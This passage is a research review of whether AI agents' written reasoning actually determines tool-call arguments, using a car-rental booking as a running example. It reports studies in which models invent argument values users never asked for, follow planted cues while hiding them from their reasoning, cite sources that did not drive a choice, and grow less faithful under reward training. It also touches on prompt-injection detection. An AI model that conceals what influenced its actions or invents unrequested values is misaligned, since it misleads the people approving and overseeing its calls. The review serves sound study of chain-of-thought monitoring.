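In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether models hallucinate when the tool they need is missing. They wrote requests that each need one of 296 tools, then withheld that tool and gave the model either no tools or only an irrelevant one. A judge model recorded a hallucination if the response claimed to use a missing tool, used the irrelevant one, or answered the question anyway. The reasoning version hallucinated more often in every pair of models they compared. With Qwen3-32B, for example, turning on reasoning raised the rate from 5.1% to 8.8% with no tools, and from 46.6% to 50.7% with an irrelevant tool.

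Training had a much larger effect. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B had a rate of 34.8% when it had no tools. Reinforcement learning on tool use raised this to 41.4% if the model called tools directly, and to 90.2% if it had to reason first. Yin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the reasoning step. But the reasoning version also learned the training task much better, with a final reward of 0.45 against 0.28, so part of the difference may reflect a stronger habit of using tools. Training on mathematics problems without tools also raised the rate.

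These results don't carry over directly to arguments. An application will usually reject a call to a nonexistent tool, but it will accept an argument value that nobody asked for, such as full insurance.

Tzanis and Klontzas (2026), in *System 1 agents*, counted the argument values that models invented. They gave nine open models 2,126 requests for medical imaging and biomedical tools, once with reasoning on and once with it off. In 174 of the requests, the user left out a value the tool requires.

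Tzanis and Klontzas define "invented" narrowly. They counted a value as grounded if it matched the reference call, appeared anywhere in the request or the schema, or was among the options their software had extracted for that argument. They excluded true-or-false values. By this definition, insurance="full" is grounded because the schema lists "full" as an option, and drop_off_city="Lisbon" is grounded because the word is in the user's message. The counts therefore miss the kind of invention that is hardest for an approver to spot. The automatic check could also flag legitimate values, so they used an independent review of 200 flagged values to calculate a lower and an upper bound for each rate.

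| Model | Calls with an invented value, reasoning on (%) | Reasoning off (%) | Missing required value invented, reasoning on (of 174) | Reasoning off (of 174) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5.5–5.7 | 13.2–18.6 | 0 | 12 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B | 8.5–8.8 | 19.7–27.8 | 0 | 34 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 17.3–17.9 | 16.8–23.7 | 28 | 97 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 11.0–11.4 | 13.3–18.8 | 16 | 99 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 10.0–10.3 | 7.4–10.4 | 31 | 48 |
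| Qwen3.8-27B | 13.0–13.4 | 9.6–13.5 | 54 | 108 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 18.6–19.2 | 10.4–14.7 | 33 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.6–10.0 | 9.9–13.9 | 19 | 85 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B | 13.0–13.4 | 15.5–21.8 | 16 | 91 |

With reasoning on, the rate of calls with an invented value was clearly lower for four models and clearly higher for one, Muse Glimmer, whose "off" setting was its lowest level of reasoning. For the other four, the ranges with reasoning on and off overlap. Gemma 4 E4B and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B had the two lowest rates with reasoning on, but they made no call for 24% and 37%, respectively, of the requests that contained everything they needed.

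Reasoning helped more when a required value was missing. Together, the nine models invented the value in 13% of cases with reasoning on and 38% with it off. Tzanis and Klontzas also report that the models handled at most 5.7% of these requests correctly, but this understates their performance because asking the user for the value got no credit. A response counted as correct only if the model made the call with the argument left empty.

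Tzanis and Klontzas had a stake in the outcome, because they were presenting a rival kind of agent that chooses values from a list and writes no text. They also gave the language models no system prompt, so the models had no instruction to avoid guessing. Still, the counts suggest that reasoning reduces some invention of values without eliminating it. The counts don't show whether the models wrote a plausible reason for each invented value, because Tzanis and Klontzas scored only the calls.

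The benchmark's accuracy score does not penalize invented argument values. A request counted as "fully correct" if the model chose the right tool, got every stated value right and left no required argument empty. Extra values were ignored, so a booking with the right car, dates and city would pass even if the model added full insurance that the user hadn't requested. Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning off had the best score of the language models, 91.3%, although at least 7.4% of its calls contained an invented value.

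### What better accuracy means for an approver

These studies compared models with and without reasoning, or gave one model's derivation to another model. Such comparisons can show that a way of prompting or training affects the calls on average, but not that a particular line of a derivation determined a particular value. None of the studies edited a model's derivation and checked whether the same model then changed its call. The only people who read derivations as part of a test were Cheng and colleagues' eight raters.

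More accurate calls help an approver because there are fewer errors to catch, but this gain can be small compared with the effect of a convincing derivation on the approver's judgement. GPT-4o fails 42.5% of ToolBench tasks without think fields and 40.8% with them. If each task is one approval decision and the approver misses half of the failures, 21.25 failures per 100 tasks get through without think fields. About the same number get through with think fields if the derivations make the approver slightly less careful, so that they miss 52.1% of the failures instead of 50%.

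## Experiments that edit the reasoning or read the model's internal state

Some researchers have tested directly whether a model's action depends on its written reasoning, mostly on simpler tasks than a booking. They cut, edit or replace the reasoning, let the model continue, and compare its action with the original. The design goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, in which Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut reasoning short, inserted mistakes or replaced it with filler.

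A second design estimates what the model will do before it has written its choice down. Researchers can stop the model partway through its reasoning, make it act at once and record the probability of each action. They can also use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. A typical probe calculates

*p* = *σ*(*w* · *h* + *b*)

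where *h* is the list of activations at one position in the text and *σ* turns the result into a probability. Researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* on examples whose outcome they know. They usually report the probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A high score means that the activations contain information that predicts the outcome, but the model may not use that information.

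### Swapping the reasoning of a file-moving agent

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that written reasoning can determine which object a command names. In its experiment, an agent works in a small file system with three log files and a report. The agent issues one command per turn and has to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. The first message lists which files are locked. A background job then occasionally switches the lock on a random file and reports which file it switched, but not whether that file is now locked. If beta.log starts out locked and the job switches it twice, it is locked again. The agent can always work out which files are locked, but only by combining messages from several turns. A command to move beta.log resembles a tool call in which the file name is the argument.

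One experiment tested two small open models with reasoning on and off, and measured the share of attempts to move or delete a log file that targeted a locked one. For Qwen3-8B, this share was 22.8% without reasoning and 1.4% to 2.3% with it, depending on how much earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. For Qwen3.5-9B, it was 15.2% without reasoning and 3.4% to 4.8% with it.

To test whether reasoning helped only by giving the models more computation, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved prompts per model and changed only the text just before the command. The table gives the share of attempts aimed at a locked file, with counts in brackets.

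| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% (21 of 43) | 40.4% (21 of 52) |
| Dots, as many as the reasoning had tokens | 46.6% (27 of 58) | 39.6% (21 of 53) |
| Reasoning from a different episode | 82.1% (23 of 28) | 40.0% (10 of 25) |
| An accurate table of locks and locations | 31.7% (32 of 101) | 15.6% (20 of 128) |
| The model's own reasoning | 5.8% (3 of 52) | 4.3% (2 of 46) |

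The counts are small, and the rates aren't comparable with those from full episodes, but the model's own reasoning clearly had an effect that the dots did not. Dots had helped in the experiments that Barez and colleagues cite, so whether filler helps evidently depends on the task. The accurate table also worked much less well than the model's own reasoning, because both models often moved files that the table listed as locked. Having the right facts wasn't enough, and the reasoning seems also to have connected those facts to the commands the task allowed.

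To test this dependence directly, Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one log file was locked, a fact that appeared once and never changed. They had the model write its reasoning for each version, then swapped the two texts. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file and moved the unlocked file in 45 of 114 pairs. With the reasoning from the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of the 114 pairs. The swap therefore had nearly the largest effect possible, since the model left even the unlocked file in place in most pairs. Qwen3.5-9B gave a similar result, moving the file in 41 of 104 pairs both when it was unlocked and when it was locked but the reasoning was swapped. When only the history changed and the reasoning stayed the same, the decision to move the file changed in at most two pairs.

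In those 43 pairs, the reasoning determined the action but misreported the source. The history listed the file as locked, but the model acted on reasoning that treated it as unlocked. An approver therefore can't assume that a derivation describes the user's message or a search result accurately just because it influenced the value.

The result was less consistent when the background job had switched the lock once, which meant the models had to update the stated value. Qwen3-8B still followed the swapped reasoning, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 when it used its own reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, the swap raised the count only from 7 to 12 of 303 pairs.

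Old reasoning can also mislead an agent. In 75 cases, an earlier note correctly recorded a file as unlocked, and the background job then locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases if the note was still in the prompt and in 10 if it wasn't. Even when the model reasoned again with the note in the prompt, it moved the file in 21 cases. In the car rental example, the agent could make the same mistake if it reasoned about prices after one search and booked after a later result had changed them.

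### A choice that settles halfway through the reasoning

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the second design in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* to follow a choice as it formed. Their agent, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, moves through a nine-by-nine text map. It has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, and it reasons before each move left, right, up or down.

Okcu and colleagues cut the reasoning at many points, forced the model to choose a move there, and recorded the probability of each of the four moves. Over 1,276 decisions, the move the agent eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. They count a choice as settled from the earliest point after which the most probable move never changes again. The most probable move changed six times on average before the choice settled, and the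 median settling point was 49% of the way through the reasoning.

In 753 decisions, the text also had an identifiable point where it committed to a move. The choice had settled before that point in all but one, by a median of 523 tokens. The model therefore typically wrote several hundred more tokens before stating a move it would already have chosen if stopped. The settling point can be identified only in hindsight, though, because someone watching at that moment couldn't know that the leading move would stay ahead.

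Okcu and colleagues found that the reasoning does influence the move. They chose 396 pairs of decisions in which the agent had made different moves, and combined the map from one decision with the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning from the other. They then forced the agent to choose a move. At all three lengths, the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning had an average probability of about 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move from the decision that supplied the map.

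They also added a single sentence asserting that the second most probable move was correct. How often this changed the forced choice depended on how strongly the model already favoured the move it would eventually make.

| Probability of the eventual move before the added sentence | Forced choice switches to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
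| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases. The model had to act right after reading the suggestion and could not reconsider it, so these percentages are probably higher than they would be for a stray sentence in an ordinary run.

### Why an early choice can still depend on the text

The two results fit together because they compare the finished reasoning with different alternatives. Let *x* be the context again, and let *r*₁…*r*ₖ be the first *k* tokens of the reasoning. Okcu and colleagues estimated

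*P*(*v* | *x*, *r*₁…*r*ₖ)

for each move *v* and looked for the point after which the same move always had the highest probability. That tells us the rest of the text no longer changed the leading choice. It doesn't tell us that the first half was idle, because the first half is part of what the probability depends on. The transplant replaces that first half with a different text, and then the choice usually changes.

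Suppose the booking agent reasons about the forty cars. Forced to choose before writing anything, it picks K-204 with a probability of 0.35. After it writes out the rates of the automatics, the probability rises to 0.92. Five hundred tokens later it writes "K-204 has the lowest daily rate of any automatic". Deleting that sentence would probably leave the booking unchanged, but replacing the list of rates with one that puts another car lowest could change it. If so, the choice was settled before the model stated it but still depended on the rates it had written out.

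An approval screen with one short line per argument may well show only the last sentence of the reasoning. If the model made its choice earlier, during the comparison, that line reports the result of reasoning the approver doesn't see. The line can still serve as a justification, since the approver can check the rates, but on its own it may have had little effect on the value.

Okcu and colleagues' agent started near 0.35, so its task required more reasoning than copying a city name such as "Porto" would.

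### When the model corrects the edit

Other experiments insert an error early in the reasoning and let the model continue. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) inverted the first reasoning step of a question-answering agent based on GPT-4o. The agent then wrote the remaining steps again, and a second model scored how similar the new answer was to the old one. Khanzadeh counted a violation if the answer stayed nearly the same.

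The violation rate was 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics and logic. In one example, the agent had to start from a denial of human-caused climate change and still reached its original answer. Khanzadeh concludes that such reasoning is a "narrative veneer". A milder explanation is that the agent corrected the false statement in a later step, which Khanzadeh describes happening often. In that case, the later steps may have affected the answer even though the first one didn't.

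The size of the experiment is also unclear. Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 queries but reports an overall violation rate of 77% from 30 reasoning traces. The rates for the three subjects can't all be shares of those 30 traces, because rates of 92% and 96% alone would require at least 35 traces. The numbers are therefore weak evidence about how often this happens. The contrast between subjects is plausible, since a model can recall a well-known fact without reasoning but more often needs to work through a calculation.

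Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, ran a much larger test with 7,186 problems and twelve open reasoning models. They placed a passage of plausible but flawed reasoning at the start of each model's own reasoning and let it continue. They kept only the cases where the flawed passage argued for a different conclusion from the one the model had originally reached. A model counted as faithful on a problem if it met these conditions:

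- In the original run, the reasoning, any explanation and the answer agreed, or the model gave a reason for changing its mind.
- The same was true of the run with the flawed passage.
- The passage changed the conclusion of the model's later reasoning, its answer, or both.

By this standard, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. The most common failure was a break in the argument after the flawed passage, as when the model switched to the right answer without mentioning the error. A complete lack of influence was less common, so the figure doesn't mean that reasoning was irrelevant in half the cases. Under the third condition, a model also fails if it openly identifies the planted error and returns to its original answer, although most people would call that good reasoning.

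An approver can, in principle, catch a silent correction by comparing the derivation with the call, without knowing what happened inside the model. For example, the derivation might argue for Lisbon while the call contains "Porto". A derivation that agrees with a wrong value is harder to catch, and RFEval's consistency conditions would not flag it.

Han and colleagues found little connection between accuracy and faithfulness once they accounted for differences between models and tasks. Training affected faithfulness more. The faithful share for the small model MiMo-7B fell from 60.1% after training on worked examples to 46.3% after further reinforcement learning, and for Olmo-3-7B it fell from 61.4% to 50.9%. Han and colleagues suspect that common rewards for format and correct answers do not encourage consistent reasoning. ToolRL uses rewards of this kind for tool calls.

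The two models from the earlier experiments also did poorly on RFEval. Qwen3-8B was faithful in 42.0% of cases and gpt-oss-20b in 32.1%, although both had closely followed swapped or transplanted reasoning before. RFEval used different tasks and also let both models continue reasoning after the edit, so they could recover. In the earlier experiments, Qwen3-8B received finished reasoning and only had to issue the command, while gpt-oss-20b had to choose a move at once.

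The effect of an edit also depends on where the new text comes from. *Thought Branches* (2025) compared different edits in scenarios where a model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other contexts had almost no effect on the model's behaviour, and the model often ignored or quickly contradicted them. Having the model rewrite its own sentence until the meaning changed had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the behaviour. Experiments with handwritten edits can therefore make reasoning look less influential than it normally is.

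An edit can also change how much a model reasons, separately from the effect of the edit's content. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that inserting random text often lengthened the reasoning by more than 50%, while paraphrasing existing text shortened it by about 60% for most models. When the answer changes after an edit, the change in reasoning length may be part of the cause.

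### Decisions that probes can read before any reasoning

Several groups have trained probes to predict tool decisions from the model's internal state at the last position of the prompt, before the model writes anything. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the probe predicts whether a model needs a tool, meaning that it fails the task without one. Across six open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, its AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.96.

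The models didn't always act on this information. When Sun and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to reason first about whether it needed a tool, its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it wrote that it would call a tool and then made no valid call. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, trained separate probes on four small models to detect whether the model needed a tool and whether it would call one. In the late layers, just before the model starts writing, the two probes relied on nearly unrelated directions in the activations. On arithmetic problems, the models either called a tool they didn't need or failed to call one they did need in 26.5% to 54.0% of cases.

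In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict, before the first word of reasoning, whether a model would call a tool. They tested two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests, and the AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations. The early predictions agreed with those made at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. These results alone don't prove that the model had already decided, because activations that only record whether any tool fits the request would also predict a call.

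They then tried to change the decision by steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations. This vector is the average activation before a tool call minus the average activation before a response without one. At the strongest setting, with reasoning on, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the requests and whether the steering was toward or away from a call. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

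In one case, the user asked the agent to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it reasoned its way to a call with volume=100, although the user hadn't mentioned volume. This is the closest example in these experiments to the insurance line in the booking, since the model produced a value nobody asked for, along with reasoning that led up to it. But it is a single example, and the researchers had pushed the model towards making a call.

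Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret such cases as reasoning that justifies a decision already made. But they applied the steering throughout the reasoning as well as before it, so it could have affected the final decision by changing the reasoning text. Their results for Qwen3-4B are consistent with this. On one set of requests, steering towards a call succeeded in 62% of cases with reasoning on and 29% with it off. This difference is hard to explain if the reasoning only justified a decision already made.

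These probes read the model's decision about whether to call a tool, not its choice of argument values. *Structured but Silent* (2026) likewise describes earlier tool probes as mostly about yes-or-no decisions or detecting failures. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) also reads which tool the model will choose. But knowing before the reasoning starts that an agent will call book_car does not show whether it has already settled on full insurance.

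In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) ran Qwen3-32B as a customer-service agent and used a probe to predict which earlier call had supplied an argument to a later one. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.792 for a prediction from the order of the calls alone. Swapping one ID for another in a tool result did not detectably change the links it found. The probe seems to detect which calls are connected but not which values pass between them, so it might link the booking to the car search without revealing why the agent took K-204. When Sun and Kazakov altered the activations at an earlier call, the probe's later reading changed, but the agent's call did not.

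In *Getting the Parameters Right*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether an argument value will match the gold answer, using the model's activations just before it writes the value. On data like its training data, the probe scored 0.986 on the same scale, against 0.914 for a prediction from the model's own token probabilities. Only 2.1% of the failed calls in their audit of seven leading models broke the schema, so the probe could warn of errors that a schema check would miss. However, it needs gold answers for training and becomes less accurate with another dataset, model or sampling setting.

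When Yu and colleagues choose between whole calls, they average the probe's scores over the arguments. In the booking, five scores of 0.98 and one of 0.60 for insurance would average 0.92, above the 0.9 threshold they often use. An approver would do better to see the six scores separately. Even then, the approver would learn from a low insurance score only that "full" may be wrong, not where the value came from.

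### Editing the line for a single argument

None of these experiments, and apparently no other published study, edits the line that derives one argument in a realistic tool call. The nearest attempt is a small test by Mouseli and Moayedi, who changed only the explicit statements about a file's lock in the model's reasoning. The edit changed the move in only one pair, apparently because the move followed the conclusions and plan in the rest of the text. If a booking agent behaves the same way, changing the line that gives a car's rate might not change which car it books, provided the plan to book K-204 still appears later in the reasoning.

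In one small test, asking a model to explain each step made its answers depend only slightly more on those steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 judge the sentiment of 100 short texts. The measure of how much answers depended on individual steps was 14.1% with an ordinary prompt. It was 15.4% with a prompt that asked why each step was necessary and what would change without it, which also led the model to write more steps. A developer who asks for a one-line derivation of each tool-call argument may see a similarly small effect, though judging sentiment needs less reasoning than many tool calls.

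Researchers can freely edit the reasoning of open models, which partly explains why the detailed experiments used models of 4 to 20 billion parameters. Han and colleagues found commercial models harder to test. Some providers check that the reasoning sent back to a model is unaltered, and when the team supplied reasoning through the conversation instead, the models often treated it as the user's words. It is therefore much less certain how strongly the tool-call arguments of large commercial agents depend on their written reasoning.

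To test the booking, researchers could keep everything before the insurance line fixed and have the model write that line many times. In some runs it might write that the user wants a worry-free trip, and in others that the user asked for the cheapest car and so needs no extra cover. The researchers would then compare how often "full" follows each version. The same test separated models A and B, but here the model writes the lines itself, which avoids the problem of foreign text. To learn why the model wrote one line more often than the other, the researchers would have to change the user's message or the search results.

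## Experiments that change the source text or plant a hidden cue

Other experiments change something the model reads. Researchers give the model the same task with and without the change, let it reason freely both times, and compare the outputs. If the outputs differ, they check whether the reasoning includes the change. This tests whether the reasoning is a complete record of what affected the output, which can't be learned by editing the reasoning to see if the output changes. Most of these experiments use multiple-choice questions, where a changed answer is easy to spot, and only a few recent ones look at tool-call arguments.

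### Planted cues in exam questions

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*, they added features to the prompt that favoured one answer, such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers or an opinion from a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning didn't mention the added feature. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* criticises common readings of this result, but accepts that the result rules out the simplest picture, in which the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning.

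Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the method to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, using questions from the exam benchmarks MMLU and GPQA. A later replication, *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026), reprints their six cues. Each points to one option, X:

- The user thinks the answer is X.
- An earlier turn shows the model itself answering X.
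- A black square marks the right option in ten worked examples, and marks X in the real question.
- Metadata above the question lists X as the answer.
- Leaked grading code accepts only X.
- A message tells the model that it has gained unauthorised access and that the answer is X.

When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning in settings that rewarded following cues. The models came to rely on the cues more, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

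Newer models appear to disclose cues more often. Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with the same six kinds of cue, always pointing to a wrong answer. The five cues that added text to the prompt changed the answer in 10,276 of 29,880 runs, and the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of those. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by cue, from 35.5% when the cue was an answer the model had supposedly given earlier to 79.4% when the cue referred to unauthorised access.

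Part of the apparent improvement comes from the method. Young's cues were more explicit than the original ones, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% on them, nearly twice its earlier figure. Classifying the same 10,276 answers a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Young argues in a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), that a disclosure rate is not an objective property of a model.

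The replication covered thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 models. All thirty followed some cues to wrong answers, although Anthropic had written that its recent models used such cues too rarely for the test to work. The GPT-5.6 models followed cues to wrong answers relatively often and rarely mentioned them, but their provider shows only a summary of the reasoning, so the full text may mention the cues more often. An automated research system built at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the experiments, and the human author is about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

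All thirty models disclosed cues less often when the cue was correct. The median gap was 34 percentage points, or 19 after the author dropped questions that the model sometimes answered correctly without a cue. If tool calls show the same pattern, the derivation of a correct value is especially likely to omit what influenced it, and an approver who checks only whether the value is right would not notice the omission.

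A model may also acknowledge a cue in its reasoning but leave it out of the answer a user sees. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched for words related to the cue in 10,506 cases where a model had followed it. In 55.4% of them, such words appeared in the reasoning but not in the visible answer, and in another 11.8% they appeared in neither. These figures are approximate, because a keyword can appear without an admission that the cue mattered. But they suggest that an approver who sees only the agent's final message misses many acknowledgements.

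### Cues that take work to use

In August 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* in reply to the pessimistic reading of these results. A model can use a clue like "the answer is X" without needing to write anything down, so METR tested clues that the model had to work out.

The tasks were mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which the model had failed in all ten attempts without help. If it got one right after receiving a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue. METR wrote 131 clues, ranging from plain statements to riddles. One gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR estimated the probability each model gave to a clue's solution when it had to respond without reasoning, and counted the clue as requiring reasoning if this was 1% or less.

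METR then examined 21,272 runs with such clues by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B, and found only three in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of working it out. OpenAI's o3 then read the reasoning without seeing the clue and judged whether the solver had used one. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. Even when the clue was simple, it identified about 99% of the runs that used one.

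METR's standard is looser than the one Chen and colleagues used. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this as faithful because the model wrote out the steps. When METR also required the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. The dream explanation would not be enough for someone approving a tool call, who needs to know where a value came from as well as how the model calculated it. METR also used a deliberately unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

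Dhoot's 2026 replication of related work, *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, similarly reports that 11 models silently followed simple cues at well above the baseline rate, but followed cues that required computation at close to the baseline rate. In the car rental, the "our pick" label would be a simple cue.

Zaman and Srivastava attribute some of the missing disclosures to tight length limits. With more room to reason, models mentioned the cue in up to 90% of cases in some settings. Like Bürger and colleagues, they found that an unmentioned cue can influence the answer by changing the reasoning. In one example, the cue led a model to reinterpret "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* likewise argues that reasoning which omits a cause often isn't just an excuse written afterwards.

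### Cues inside a tool result

Agents get much of their input from tools, and models disclose cues in tool results less often than cues in the user's message. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt also contained a cue to the user's views, either a plain summary or raw material such as emails. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result.

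Gema and colleagues looked for a statement in the reasoning that the model had decided to fit its answer to the user's views. A passing mention of those views was not enough. They calculated how often a model followed the cue silently:

silent following = (share of answers that follow the cue) × (1 − share of those that disclose it)

For example, if half the answers follow the cue and 60% of those disclose it, then 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of all answers follow it without disclosing it. The calculation distinguishes a model that rarely discloses the cues it follows from one that rarely follows cues.

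All 15 models disclosed the cue less often when it came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points, and followed it without saying so 3 to 21 points more often. Disclosure was also lower for raw material than for a summary. In the car rental, this is like the difference between the user asking for full cover and the agent inferring from an old email that the user is cautious.

Gema and colleagues then told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and state how it shaped the answer, which is close to asking for a derivation. With this instruction, the gap between how often models silently followed cues in tool results and how often they silently followed cues in user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because the models silently followed cues in user messages more often. A developer therefore can't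 assume that telling a model to name its sources will make it name the ones that mattered. However, the models in these tests were answering questions, and the researchers had written the tool calls in advance.

### Re-running the car search

Researchers can use the same method to test the derivation of a single argument by changing the source that the derivation cites. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) sets out the underlying idea that someone who reads a model's reasoning for one question should be able to predict its answer to a related one.

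In the car rental, according to the derivation, the agent chose K-204 because it had the lowest daily rate of any automatic. But if every car above K-204 in the search result has a manual gearbox, K-204 is also the first automatic in the list, and the agent may have chosen it for that reason. Both explanations lead to the same booking, so a reader can't tell from the original call which one is correct.

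A developer can edit the search result in two ways to test whether an agent chooses by price or takes the first automatic listed. The first edit raises K-204's rate so that another automatic, K-311, becomes the cheapest, and leaves the order unchanged. An agent that chooses by price should switch to K-311, while one that takes the first automatic should stay with K-204. The second edit restores the original rates and moves K-311 above K-204. The agent that chooses by price should then stay with K-204, and the other should switch to K-311.

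The developer runs each changed version 20 times and the unchanged version 20 times as a control. The counts in this table are invented.

| Search result | Runs that booked a car other than K-204 | 95% interval | Prediction if price decides | Prediction if the first automatic wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 of 20 (5%) | 1–24% | 0% | 0% |
| K-204 no longer cheapest | 8 of 20 (40%) | 22–61% | 100% | 0% |
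| K-311 moved above K-204 | 12 of 20 (60%) | 39–78% | 0% | 100% |

The intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small counts, and show which underlying rates fit each result reasonably well. Price had some effect, because the first edit raised the share of runs with another car from 5% to 40%. If the edit had made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear in only about 2% of such experiments. The order of the list also had an effect, which the derivation doesn't mention. The last two intervals overlap widely, so twenty runs are too few to tell whether price or order matters more.

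The control is necessary because a model can give different outputs for the same input. If the unchanged search had led to another car in 5 runs instead of 1, the 8 runs after the price change would be weak evidence, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about half the time. This kind of variation is common. In the thirty-model replication, a model that retried questions it had got wrong, with no cue and a total of five attempts each, got about 41% of them right at least once.

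The developer should also read the new derivations. If K-204 is no longer the cheapest but the agent still books it and says it has the lowest rate, that claim is false, and an approver with the full list could catch it.

This test needs 60 runs for one argument, so it suits a developer testing an agent before release better than an approver deciding on a pending call. It measures what the agent tends to do, not what happened in the run that produced the call. It also covers only the explanations that someone thought to test. For example, neither edit would expose the influence of an "our pick" label unless the developer also removed the label or moved it to another car.

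### Measuring which text influenced a tool call

Some security tools try to detect prompt injection by measuring how much each piece of text influences a tool call. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or email to make an agent act against its user. One common method removes each piece of text in turn and measures how much less likely the model is to make the same call.

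Outside text can legitimately have a strong influence on a tool call. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice without giving her account number. The agent has to look the number up, so the tool result must influence the call, but the user still chose the recipient. Likewise, the user chose the cheapest automatic, and the ID K-204 could come only from the search result.

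In 24 test cases, Ahad and colleagues moved one required value from the user's message to a legitimate tool result, while keeping the authorised action and its values the same. They scored each call by how much support it had from the user's request compared with outside text, and a lower score meant the call looked more like an attack. Moving the value lowered the score in all 24 cases with both scoring models, by an average of 1.18 with Llama-3.3-70B and 1.01 with Gemma-3-12B. Replacing the action with one the user hadn't authorised, such as a transfer to someone else, lowered the average score by a further 0.53 and 0.46 respectively, which was less than the drop from the harmless move.

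That is a problem for a tool meant to block attacks, but it is encouraging for checking derivations. The value that moved accounted for 99.7% of the shift with Llama and 96.4% with Gemma, so the measure tracked the value to its new source. A developer could compare the source the measure identifies with the one cited in the derivation. However, the 24 cases were artificial, and the models scored fixed calls instead of choosing their own. Even an accurate measure would not show whether a source should have determined the value.

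Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, tested the choice of tool and two argument values in each of 450 tasks that they wrote or adapted. They added one statement to each task and changed only whether its source was labelled trusted or untrusted. Changing the label changed what the model did in 5.4% of cases when the statement contradicted the correct choice, compared with 1.7% when the statement agreed with the correct choice.

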